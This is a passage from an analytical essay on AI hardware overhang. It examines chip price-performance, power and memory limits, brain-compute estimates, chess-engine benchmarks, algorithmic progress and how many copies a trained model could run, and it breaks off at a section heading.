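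Almost all of that growth came in one jump. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Three years with a single jump would be weak evidence for a trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar result. Nvidia's GB300, on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Computing power per dollar therefore grew 37-fold in nine years, again doubling every 1.7 years.

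The delay argument depends heavily on which estimate is used. After a 20-year delay, growth of 49% a year gives an overhang ratio of about 2,900, while a doubling time of 4.8 years gives only 18. Prices also depend on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar as the GB300 in late 2025, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners for chips it designs itself, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia cut its margin, price-performance would improve without any technical progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls even faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but better algorithms and market forces contribute to that as well as hardware.

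The largest machines have grown much faster than price-performance. Pilz and colleagues give these growth rates for leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025:

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Computing power per chip | 1.6× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× |
| Electrical power required | 2.0× |
| Computing power per watt | 1.34× |

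More chips and better chips contributed equally to the growth, but the better chips also cost more. Computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and spending 1.9-fold, so computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, doubling every two and a half years. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 70% of the growth and cheaper computing for 30%. The fastest conventional supercomputer improved more slowly, by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to specialised AI chips and faster growth in investment. Their data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so these rates are approximate.

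The expansion continued into 2026. Epoch AI's regularly updated *Trends in AI* shows that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The original Colossus had 200,000 chips of roughly that class in March 2025, so the record rose about 7.5-fold in less than two years, faster than the earlier trend.

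The delay formula assumes a fixed budget, but the world's stock of chips also grows as budgets do, so the worldwide overhang could grow much faster than price-performance. But spending on this scale depends on AI already being useful. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for better infrastructure, which makes AI systems more capable, which attracts more users and investment. If AI software had made little progress, few companies would have spent billions of dollars on machines to run it.

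### How long can the growth continue?

Improving chips takes more and more work. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Keeping Moore's law going therefore took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of about 7% a year.

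Thorstad also points to cost and physical limits. New factories cost billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it already has. According to Epoch AI, AI chips were still improving quickly in 2025, but that improvement can come from better designs as well as smaller transistors. Either way, the premise that computers keep improving even if nobody can write human-level software is true only while somebody has another reason to pay for the research.

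Memory chips and electricity are more immediate limits. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency finding that a shortage of this memory began in 2025 and will probably last until at least the end of 2027. The agency also expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, with consumption by AI-focused facilities tripling.

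Those electricity forecasts imply that computing power will grow much more slowly than 2.5-fold a year. If computing power per watt continues to improve by a factor of 1.34 a year, each unit of electricity will do about 4.3 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2025. With three times the electricity, AI data centres could do about 13 times as much computing, whereas five years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply it by 98. The comparison is rough, because the 2.5-fold rate describes new chips and the largest machines, not all the computers in use. But the gap is so large that chip sales would have to slow, efficiency would have to improve much faster, or data centres would have to use far more electricity than the agency expects.

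Pilz and colleagues also regard electricity as the main obstacle. If their trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They think the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site uses that much power. Companies might avoid this limit by spreading a training run over several sites. Epoch AI estimates that even a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer whose human-level software had just started working would depend on existing data centres in the meantime.

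### Memory and the links between chips

A chip can do arithmetic only as fast as data reach it. Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years, the peak computing power of server hardware rose about 60,000-fold (tripling every two years), while memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, rose only about 100-fold (1.6-fold every two years), and the bandwidth of the links between chips about 30-fold (1.4-fold every two years). The gap has kept widening in more recent chips, with computing power rising about sevenfold from Nvidia's A100 to its B200 and memory bandwidth about fourfold.

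Engineers use a simple formula for the resulting limit:

achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (bytes delivered per second × FLOPs done per byte)

Suppose a chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and its memory delivers 4 × 10^12 bytes a second. A program must do at least 250 operations on each byte to reach that peak. One that does only two reaches 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than 1% of the peak, and doubling the number of arithmetic units wouldn't speed it up.

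Gholami and colleagues compared two language models, BERT-Base and GPT-2, on the same Intel processor. The models are similar in size and needed about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer. BERT processes a whole passage at once, while GPT-2 produces one token at a time, so the processor has to fetch GPT-2's parameters from memory again for each token. A chip serving many users together can use each parameter several times per fetch, so running more conversations is often an easier way to get more output from the same hardware than speeding up one.

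Moving data also uses a lot of energy. According to Patel and Singh, fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes only a few. Programs that reuse the data they fetch therefore leave more of a limited electricity supply for arithmetic.

When a model is spread across many chips, the delays and coordination between them become the main constraint, according to *AI+HW 2035* (2026). Better engineering can let the links carry more data, but it can't make a signal travel faster than light. Light travels 10 centimetres during one cycle of a 3 GHz processor, so a signal takes at least a millionth of a second, or 3,000 cycles, to cross a 300-metre data centre. If each step of a program has to wait for an answer from the other side of the building, those delays limit the program's serial speed, however good the chips are.

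### What a thousand processors can do

Even with perfect memory and instant links, some parts of a task have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s, gives the resulting limit. If a fraction *p* of the work can be divided among *N* processors and the rest must run in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Suppose 95% of a task can be split among processors. On 1,000 processors it takes 0.05 + 0.95/1,000, or 0.05095, of the original time, so it runs about 19.6 times as fast. Adding more processors can't make it run more than 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% takes as long as before. Thorstad applies the same reasoning to AI systems that improve themselves. If nine-tenths of a program's component processes can be sped up and the rest can't, the program can become at most ten times as fast.

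The owner of 1,000 processors could instead run several such tasks at once:

| Tasks running at once | Processors per task | Speed of each task | Total work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.9 | 690 |
| 10 | 100 | 16.8 | 168 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 19.6 |

Putting all the processors on one task gives the fastest answer but does only about 2% as much total work as giving each processor its own task. Moving from 100 processors per task to 1,000 makes each task only 17% faster and cuts total output by almost nine-tenths. For an AI with an overhang ratio of 1,000 and the same limit on splitting its work, the best use of the hardware would usually be to run many moderately fast copies.

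Nobody knows what *p* would be for a human-level program, and the speed-up depends heavily on it. If 99.9% of the work could be split, 1,000 processors would give a speed-up of 500. The brain is some evidence that thinking can be highly parallel, since its neurons are so slow. Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size, but a larger neural network gives each processor more to do, so hardware that can't make a system faster may still make it more capable.

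If single-thread performance kept growing at its 2004–2011 rate, a 20-year delay would make one sequence of instructions run about 40 times faster. Computing power per dollar would grow about 2,900-fold over the same delay at Epoch AI's rate. The remaining factor of about 70 would speed up a single system only if its work could be divided among many processors. This weakens any argument that human-level AI will think a thousand times faster if it arrives late because CPUs will be a thousand times faster by then.

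Yudkowsky's 2008 comparison between neurons and processors running at two billion cycles a second is still accurate because clock speeds have changed so little. If that difference in speed allows a program to think much faster than a human, the hardware for it has existed since the mid-2000s, and waiting for newer computers adds little to the advantage. Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion holds up better because they allowed for copies and larger systems as well as speed. On present hardware trends, a longer delay would mainly increase the number or size of the first human-level systems.

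## Has AI been held back by hardware or by software?

A large overhang requires software to arrive long after the hardware it needs, so it matters which of the two has held AI back. Researchers already disagreed about this in the early 1970s. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in many essays that existing computers were good enough for human-level AI. He thought the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. His student Hans Moravec was trying to get a computer to judge distances from pairs of camera images. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time, so it had to be even further from doing the work of a whole nervous system.

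If McCarthy was right, surplus hardware has been accumulating for over fifty years, whereas Moravec's view implies that the surplus began much later and may still be small.

### When did computers match the brain?

Moravec made three estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain, each ten times the previous one. In 1974, he compared the number of switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits, and got about 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s, he started from the retina, whose function he could compare with his own vision programs, and scaled up by the number of neurons to get 10^13. In the 1990s, he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

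Moravec (1998) explains the last calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer needs 10^9 instructions per second to do a retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second. As a check, Moravec rated Deep Blue's chess chips as equivalent to a computer doing 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is loose because nobody has measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov used.

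Ray Kurzweil's figure was 200 times higher. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he predicted that within about twenty years, $1,000 would buy the brain's 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or 200 for each of a hundred trillion connections between neurons. Dettmers (2015) says Kurzweil predicted the hardware for 2020 and human-level AI for 2030, and disputes the 2020 date.

Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware. In 2020, Nvidia's V100 chip cost about $10,000 and did up to 10^14 FLOP/s. At that rate, $1,000 bought 10^13 FLOP/s, 2,000 times less than he expected. Moravec had predicted that home computers would reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, his target was only ten times what $1,000 bought in 2020, with almost ten years to go.

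Neither thought hardware alone would be enough. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. AI Impacts objects that he never estimated how many years this would take or compared it with hardware progress, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

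A more careful estimate came from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He relied most on counting the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections across which neurons signal. Carlsmith thought it most plausible that each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, and he allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs for the effect of each signal at a synapse:

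(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 signals per second) × (1 to 100 FLOPs) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

This calculation leaves out learning and the brain's slower chemical signals. Carlsmith guessed that they wouldn't add much to the total, mostly because they are slower, rarer or less precise than ordinary signals between neurons.

Carlsmith's other methods gave a wide range of results. One started from a neural network that recognises images, which needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten images a second. He guessed what share of the brain does the same job and how far the network fell short of human vision, and got 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Scaling up from neural networks that model the retina gave 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He also used the physical limit on the energy needed to erase information, which would allow an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts to do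 at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This isn't a strict upper bound for the brain, because its operations may not resemble FLOPs.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's work, given the right software. He thought it less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a cleverer design might use far fewer.

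An H100, on sale since 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain. The table also compares each estimate with Colossus 2, the data centre with 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

| Estimate of the brain's computing power | FLOP/s | H100s to match one brain | Brains matched by Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 0.1 | 15 million |
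| Carlsmith, central | 10^15 | 1 | 1.5 million |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 20 | 75,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of the signal-counting range | 10^17 | 100 | 15,000 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% likely to be too low | 10^21 | 1 million | 1.5 |

Colossus 2 is one data centre among many, so the world's stock of AI chips must be at least several times larger. Even on the last row, that stock would match a few brains.

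The date when hardware matched the brain depends on the budget. IBM's Roadrunner was the first supercomputer to reach Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, in 2008. By 2020, ten V100 GPUs could reach it for about $100,000. AI Impacts uses a standard between these two, that the hardware should cost no more than a person. At $100 an hour for three years of continuous use, the budget is about $2.6 million. At AI Impacts' 2017 prices, that bought between 8 × 10^14 and 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so on Carlsmith's figure, affordable hardware matched the brain by about 2017.

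The date is very uncertain because estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain vary widely. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers about 13 doublings, or 23 years of improvement at the rate Epoch AI found for recent AI chips. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28, though these include the much higher figures for emulating a brain in detail. Carlsmith warns that the experts he spoke to may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

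### Enough to run, but enough to train?

In 2008, a computer existed that could probably do as much computation as a brain, but no program came close to using it as well as a brain would. AI Impacts argues that if hardware mattered much more than software, human-level AI should appear at roughly the time hardware matches the brain. There is a substantial chance that this time has already passed, which is some evidence for McCarthy's side of the argument, that hardware isn't so important.

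But these estimates concern the computing power needed to run a system, and training one takes far more. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Training turns computing power and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs to train. A machine of 10^15 FLOP/s would need about ten years to do this, running at its peak the whole time. So even if Roadrunner's owners had known exactly how to build GPT-3 in 2008, they would have finished training it in about 2018, and GPT-3 was well short of human-level AI. This supports Moravec, although a shortage of training hardware can still leave a large overhang once the system works.

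Judging old machines by their FLOP/s can also overstate what they could do. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and fast enough connections to keep the arithmetic units busy, and actual brain simulations have run short of both. Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, but he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program had to recompute the wiring at every time step.

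### New chess programs on old computers

Chess allows a more direct test, because old computers and old programs still work, and the Elo rating system measures playing strength. A player with a 200-point Elo lead scores about three points out of four. If software had been the main constraint in the 1990s, a modern program running on a 1990s computer should play much better than the programs of that time did.

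For *Measuring hardware overhang*, Michael Hippke ran 10,000 games between the chess program Stockfish 8 and slowed-down versions of itself, with older programs included for calibration. He slowed Stockfish by limiting how many positions it could search in each game. He then converted that number into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and MIPS into the year when an ordinary computer was that fast. He thought his estimates of computing power were off by perhaps 20%, and certainly by less than 50%.

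Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400 at 2019 computer speeds and reached Kasparov's 2,850 with only 68 MIPS, slightly less than the 70 MIPS of a 100 MHz PC processor from 1994. The better software was equivalent to at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. Its advantage was smaller on the slower PCs of the 1980s, because no program can do much with so little computation.

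The gap looks even larger beside Deep Blue, but most of that machine's computing power could only be used to process chess moves. Moravec's rating of its chess chips comes to 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times what Stockfish needed to play at Kasparov's level. He put its general-purpose power at about 1,000 MIPS, so in 1997 Deep Blue could have run about 15 copies of Stockfish at that level. New software can't necessarily use hardware designed for old software. Hippke makes the same point about AI. If human-level AI depends on a new kind of chip, existing chips can't run it, and the overhang stays small until factories have made enough new ones.

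In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing version of the opposite experiment, running an old program on a new computer. He wanted to know how easy it is to improve software. He granted that chess wasn't the most relevant domain to future AI, but it has a long history and clear measurements.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first played Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against a then-current version of Stockfish for 1,000 games. Rebel lost all of them, which showed that it was worse but not by how much. He then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. Good processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times faster at running the program over that period. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as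 the 2021 version. Software therefore contributed about five doublings and hardware about three.

Giving the old version eight times the computation closed 30% of the ratings gap by one measure and 50% by another. Hippke concluded that algorithms explain 50–70% of the progress. However, he tested only games lasting 30 seconds or less, and eight years of one program's history is a small sample.

These results favour software more than the history of Deep Blue alone would suggest, but they don't show that a jump occurred. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the rating of the best chess program never rose by more than ten years' worth of normal progress at once between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump they mention, in 2008, was worth four years. Programmers found Stockfish's improvements one at a time, and at each stage the best programs used the hardware available, so the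 ten-year overhang would have existed only if someone had had the finished program in 1994.

Chess may also be a poor model for AI in general. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* suggests that progress in board games may have come mostly from hardware, while progress in general AI may come from algorithms. If so, the smooth progress in chess is weak evidence about how suddenly general AI will improve.

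In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace collected performance records for logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning, and estimated, where she could, how much of each improvement came from faster computers. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs had gained about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year for three decades. Hardware accounted for roughly half of the improvement in both games. According to Brundage's summary, Grace found overall that algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as hardware.

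Grace's data are biased towards software. She noted that some of the cases, including several of the physics simulations and a class of optimisation problems, had attracted attention because their algorithms had improved so much. Hardware's share of the improvement might be larger for typical problems.

### How much of machine learning's progress came from algorithms?

Researchers can measure progress in machine learning algorithms by how much computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), of OpenAI, did this for image recognition. They trained later networks only until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. By 2019, this took 44 times less computation than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost of computation by a factor of 11 over the same period, so by this measure algorithms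 contributed more than chips.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) fitted a statistical model to results from more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023. The researchers estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. They found that larger training runs had contributed more to the overall gains than better algorithms.

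MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates, from the findings of Ho and colleagues, that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. It also reports that the computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Multiplied together, these give combined growth of 13.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, computation accounts for 58% of that growth and algorithms for 42%.

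Most of the extra computation came from larger budgets and longer training runs rather than cheaper chips. If price-performance improved by 49% a year, it accounts for about 15% of the combined growth, while larger budgets and longer runs account for another 43%. These shares are rough because the growth rates come from different periods and the size of many of the largest training runs is known only from outside estimates. For 2022–2024, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth in training computation runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

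MacAskill and Moorhouse add a further threefold gain a year for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and teaching models to use tools. The threefold figure is Anthropic's informal estimate. Including it would raise the combined gain to about 40-fold a year and reduce computation's share to about 41%.

Gains in training efficiency don't directly show how much computation a model needs to run, which is the denominator of the overhang ratio. *The Price of Progress* gives a more direct estimate. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it estimates that algorithmic efficiency for running models has improved roughly threefold a year, similar to the estimate for training.

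### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

All these figures treat algorithmic progress as a single multiplier that applies equally to small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period, and found that the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other papers that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold, for a total gain of less than 100-fold.

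They found much of the rest when they varied the size of the models. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that can process all the words of a training passage at once, while the older LSTM design has to go through them in order. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation. Taking this into account, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain at the scale of the largest models, most of it from the change to transformers. For small models, algorithms had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied.

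Suppose a new design halves the computation needed on a small training run, and its advantage doubles with every hundredfold increase in scale. On a run ten billion times larger, it needs 64 times less computation than the old design. A researcher who discovered it when only small runs were possible would see a twofold improvement and might not think it worth pursuing. Similarly, Hippke found that better chess software helps less on very slow machines.

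If most good ideas work well only on large computers, people tend to find and adopt them soon after those computers become available. That makes a large overhang less likely, because software doesn't fall decades behind. But if researchers miss such an idea for a long time, computers will be much bigger when they find it, so the idea will have a larger advantage and a large overhang becomes more likely.

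The contributions of hardware and software are also difficult to separate, because each affects the other. Researchers need hardware to test algorithms, so some of the progress credited to algorithms is due to hardware. Software can also make existing hardware useful. Brundage cites DistBelief and Gorila, two Google systems that let a single neural network train on a large cluster of computers. Without such software, a cluster was of little use for training one network, however many processors it had.

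Larger training runs have produced about half of the measured gains in machine learning. This conflicts with the simplest reading of the brain comparison, that affordable hardware matched the brain by 2017 and only ideas were missing. If that were right, more hardware shouldn't have helped much since. Developers have been able to substitute computing power for ideas, and Christiano expects little overhang when they can. However, these measurements only track performance on tasks that current methods can already do to some extent. If human-level AI needs an ability that current methods lack altogether, a missing idea could hold it back for years without affecting any of these figures.

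### Has anything like this happened before?

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that stopped improving while the things they depended on kept getting better, then caught up rapidly once progress resumed. He found no convincing example. This is some evidence against overhangs, but it is more relevant to overhangs caused by deliberate pauses than to those caused by a missing idea. Few other technologies depend on anything that improves as quickly as computers, so there may have been few chances for a large overhang to build up.

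Moravec describes the reverse case, in which the ideas already existed but were not being used. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that integrated circuits were close to their limits. Chip progress sped up instead, because research laboratories had found solutions years earlier. Most engineers, busy perfecting established processes, had barely noticed them. Once the need became acute, the industry spent enormous sums turning these solutions into products.

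AI may have had a hardware overhang in 1990. Moravec says that general computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding fell, the number of research groups grew, and laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. This weakens one of Shulman and Sandberg's arguments, that machine intelligence had improved far less than hardware since 1970. For the first twenty of those years, most AI researchers didn't have the better hardware.

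From 1990, the power available to individual AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs that could read ordinary print appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared after they reached 100 MIPS. In 1996, a program running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec took this as evidence that AI improves at the same pace as researchers' computers. He chose the examples himself, and software was improving too, but the timing fits his view better than McCarthy's, and AI took most of a decade to catch up.

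The turn to neural networks in 2012 is a stronger candidate for a hardware overhang. Dettmers writes that good ideas from the 1990s had been unworkable because computers were too slow, and that progress was rapid once researchers used graphics processors. AlexNet trained for less than a week on two graphics cards sold for video games, and it won that year's main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. People had already bought millions of such cards, which became useful for AI as soon as someone wrote the right software.

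That was a real hardware overhang, but a short one. Nvidia made its graphics processors much easier to program for general calculations in 2007, about five years before AlexNet. For most of the time since the 1990s, inadequate hardware had held back ideas that already existed.

AlexNet's success led developers to use the rest of the surplus computing power, but this took years. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the computation in the largest training runs doubled about every three and a half months after 2012, growing about 300,000-fold in under six years. At a doubling time of 1.7 years, price-performance would have improved only about tenfold in that time. Nearly all of the increase came from developers using more chips for longer, which they could have afforded earlier if they had expected it to work.

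Something similar happened after GPT-3, except that the unused resource was money. In July 2020, Jones judged a $1 billion project immediately affordable. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. By outside estimates, it took about 70 times as much computation to train as GPT-3, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said it had cost more than $100 million, about 20 times Jones's figure for GPT-3. The money was available, as Jones said, but nearly three years later the leading developer was known to have spent only a fraction of that $1 billion on a single model.

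In both cases, developers had to design larger models, obtain chips and train the models before they could use the surplus. The owner of a finished human-level system could skip most of this and copy the system onto chips that were already running, so neither precedent rules out a much faster change.

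## How many copies could run once a system is trained, and how fast could each one think?

Training a model usually takes far more computing power than running it, so even if human-level AI arrives early, its developer could already have much more computing power than the AI needs to run. *If Anyone Builds It* gives this as one reason to doubt that developing AI quickly would keep the overhang small.

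According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, companies commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs (graphics processors), while each running instance needs only a few dozen. The training hardware could therefore run roughly a thousand instances. Each instance is a group of chips holding one set of parameters, and it can handle a hundred or more separate conversations at once. Each conversation could be a separate worker, so the number of copies is much larger than the number of instances.

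### Counting the copies

Let *N* be the number of parameters in a language model, *D* the number of tokens in its training text and *T* the length of training in seconds. The model does about 2*N* FLOPs for each token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about 6*N* FLOPs per token, 2*N* to process the token and 4*N* to work out how each parameter should change. The whole run therefore takes about 6*ND* FLOPs, and a cluster that finishes it in *T* seconds does 6*ND*/*T* FLOP/s. If the same cluster then runs the model instead, it can process

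tokens per second = (6*ND* ÷ *T*) ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*/*T*

A larger model takes more compute to run, but it also needs a larger cluster to train in the same time, so the number of parameters cancels out of the calculation of how many copies the training cluster could run.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The cluster can then process about 5.2 million tokens per second, enough for 520,000 copies writing 10 tokens a second each. If a copy at that speed matches a person's pace, the overhang ratio on the developer's own machines is 520,000. If price-performance doubled every two years, it would take 38 years to create a surplus that large.

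The formula assumes that the chips do as much useful arithmetic per second when running the model as they did during training, but they usually do less. If they do a tenth as much, the cluster supports 52,000 copies. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates that chips do a fifth to a third as much useful arithmetic per second when a model generates text as when it processes a prompt. Processing a prompt resembles training because the chips handle many tokens at once, so his estimate suggests between 100,000 and 170,000 copies.

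Counting chips gives a similar answer. A cluster of 30,000 GPUs could hold 1,000 instances of 30 GPUs each. In Erdil's most economical arrangements for five well-known models, each instance handles 58 to 247 conversations at once. At 100 conversations per instance, the cluster would run 100,000 copies.

The surplus has grown because developers train on more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs to train, which implies about 300 billion tokens. If training had taken the same 100 days, its cluster could have run only about 10,000 copies by the simple formula, a fiftieth as many.

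Other assumptions produce far larger numbers. Tom Davidson of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy gave an example, which the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes in its account of his 2023 report on takeoff. He assumed that training a human-level system takes 10^32 FLOPs with 2020 algorithms, that the training run lasts four months, and that running one system takes 10^16 FLOP/s. A tenth of the training cluster could then run 100 million systems.

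The whole cluster could run a billion copies, about 2,000 times as many as in the 15-trillion-token example. Almost all of this difference comes from how much training Davidson assumed. In his example, creating the system takes as much computing as running one copy for 300 million years, compared with about 140,000 years in the 15-trillion-token example. His training run is about 300 million times the size of GPT-3's. A developer that reached human level with a much smaller training run would have far fewer copies on the first day.

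### Longer training and longer thinking

Developers now train models with reinforcement learning as well as on existing text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This adds to the cost of training but doesn't necessarily add to the surplus. Another 100 days of reinforcement learning on the same cluster wouldn't change the number of copies it could run. That number rises only if the developer buys more chips to finish sooner.

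Reinforcement learning can also increase the computation each copy needs for a task. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, it makes new tasks possible largely because models learn to make productive use of longer outputs, including written reasoning and tool use. If the first human-level system needs 100 times as many tokens for the same work, the 520,000 copies would do only as much as 5,200 could without the extra reasoning. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also concludes that a developer relying on heavy inference could serve fewer copies of each new model at once, and that the first human-level systems would cost more to run.

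This restores part of Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case. A developer might first reach human-level performance by letting a model think for a very long time, or by running many attempts at each problem and choosing the best. At the extreme, running one system at human speed could take up the whole cluster. The training surplus is large only if the finished model works well without much extra computing.

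Sparse models also complicate the count. They divide many of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. The formula still works if *N* counts only the parameters used for each token, since training and running the model do arithmetic only with those. But the chips must store all the parameters, and an instance serving many conversations must read nearly all of them at each step. If each token uses one expert in 32, a single conversation needs about 3% of the expert parameters at each step, while Erdil's formula implies that 100 conversations need 96% if their experts are selected independently.

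Long tasks use up memory as well. To write a new token, a typical model rereads stored data about every earlier token in the conversation. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a model with 244 gigabytes of parameters, reads 36 gigabytes of this data per token when the conversation is 100,000 tokens long. With more than seven such conversations on the same chips, reading the stored data takes longer than reading the parameters, because the copies share the parameters but each has its own stored data. DeepSeek-V3, a newer design, stores about a sixth as much per token, so the amount depends heavily on how developers build the model.

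The developer may also want its chips for other work, such as training the next model or serving existing customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Owners would therefore have to take most of the chips for a new system from paying customers. They would probably do so quickly if human-level work earned more, but the number of copies running on the first day would depend on how much existing work they were willing to interrupt.

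Even more copies could run outside the developer's own cluster, because much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In early 2024, a leading model probably needed between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOPs per token, according to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on a discussion forum. At the higher figure, a copy that writes 10 tokens a second needs 10^13 FLOP/s. Colossus 2, with its 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could run 15 million such copies at a tenth of its peak speed.

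### How fast can one copy write?

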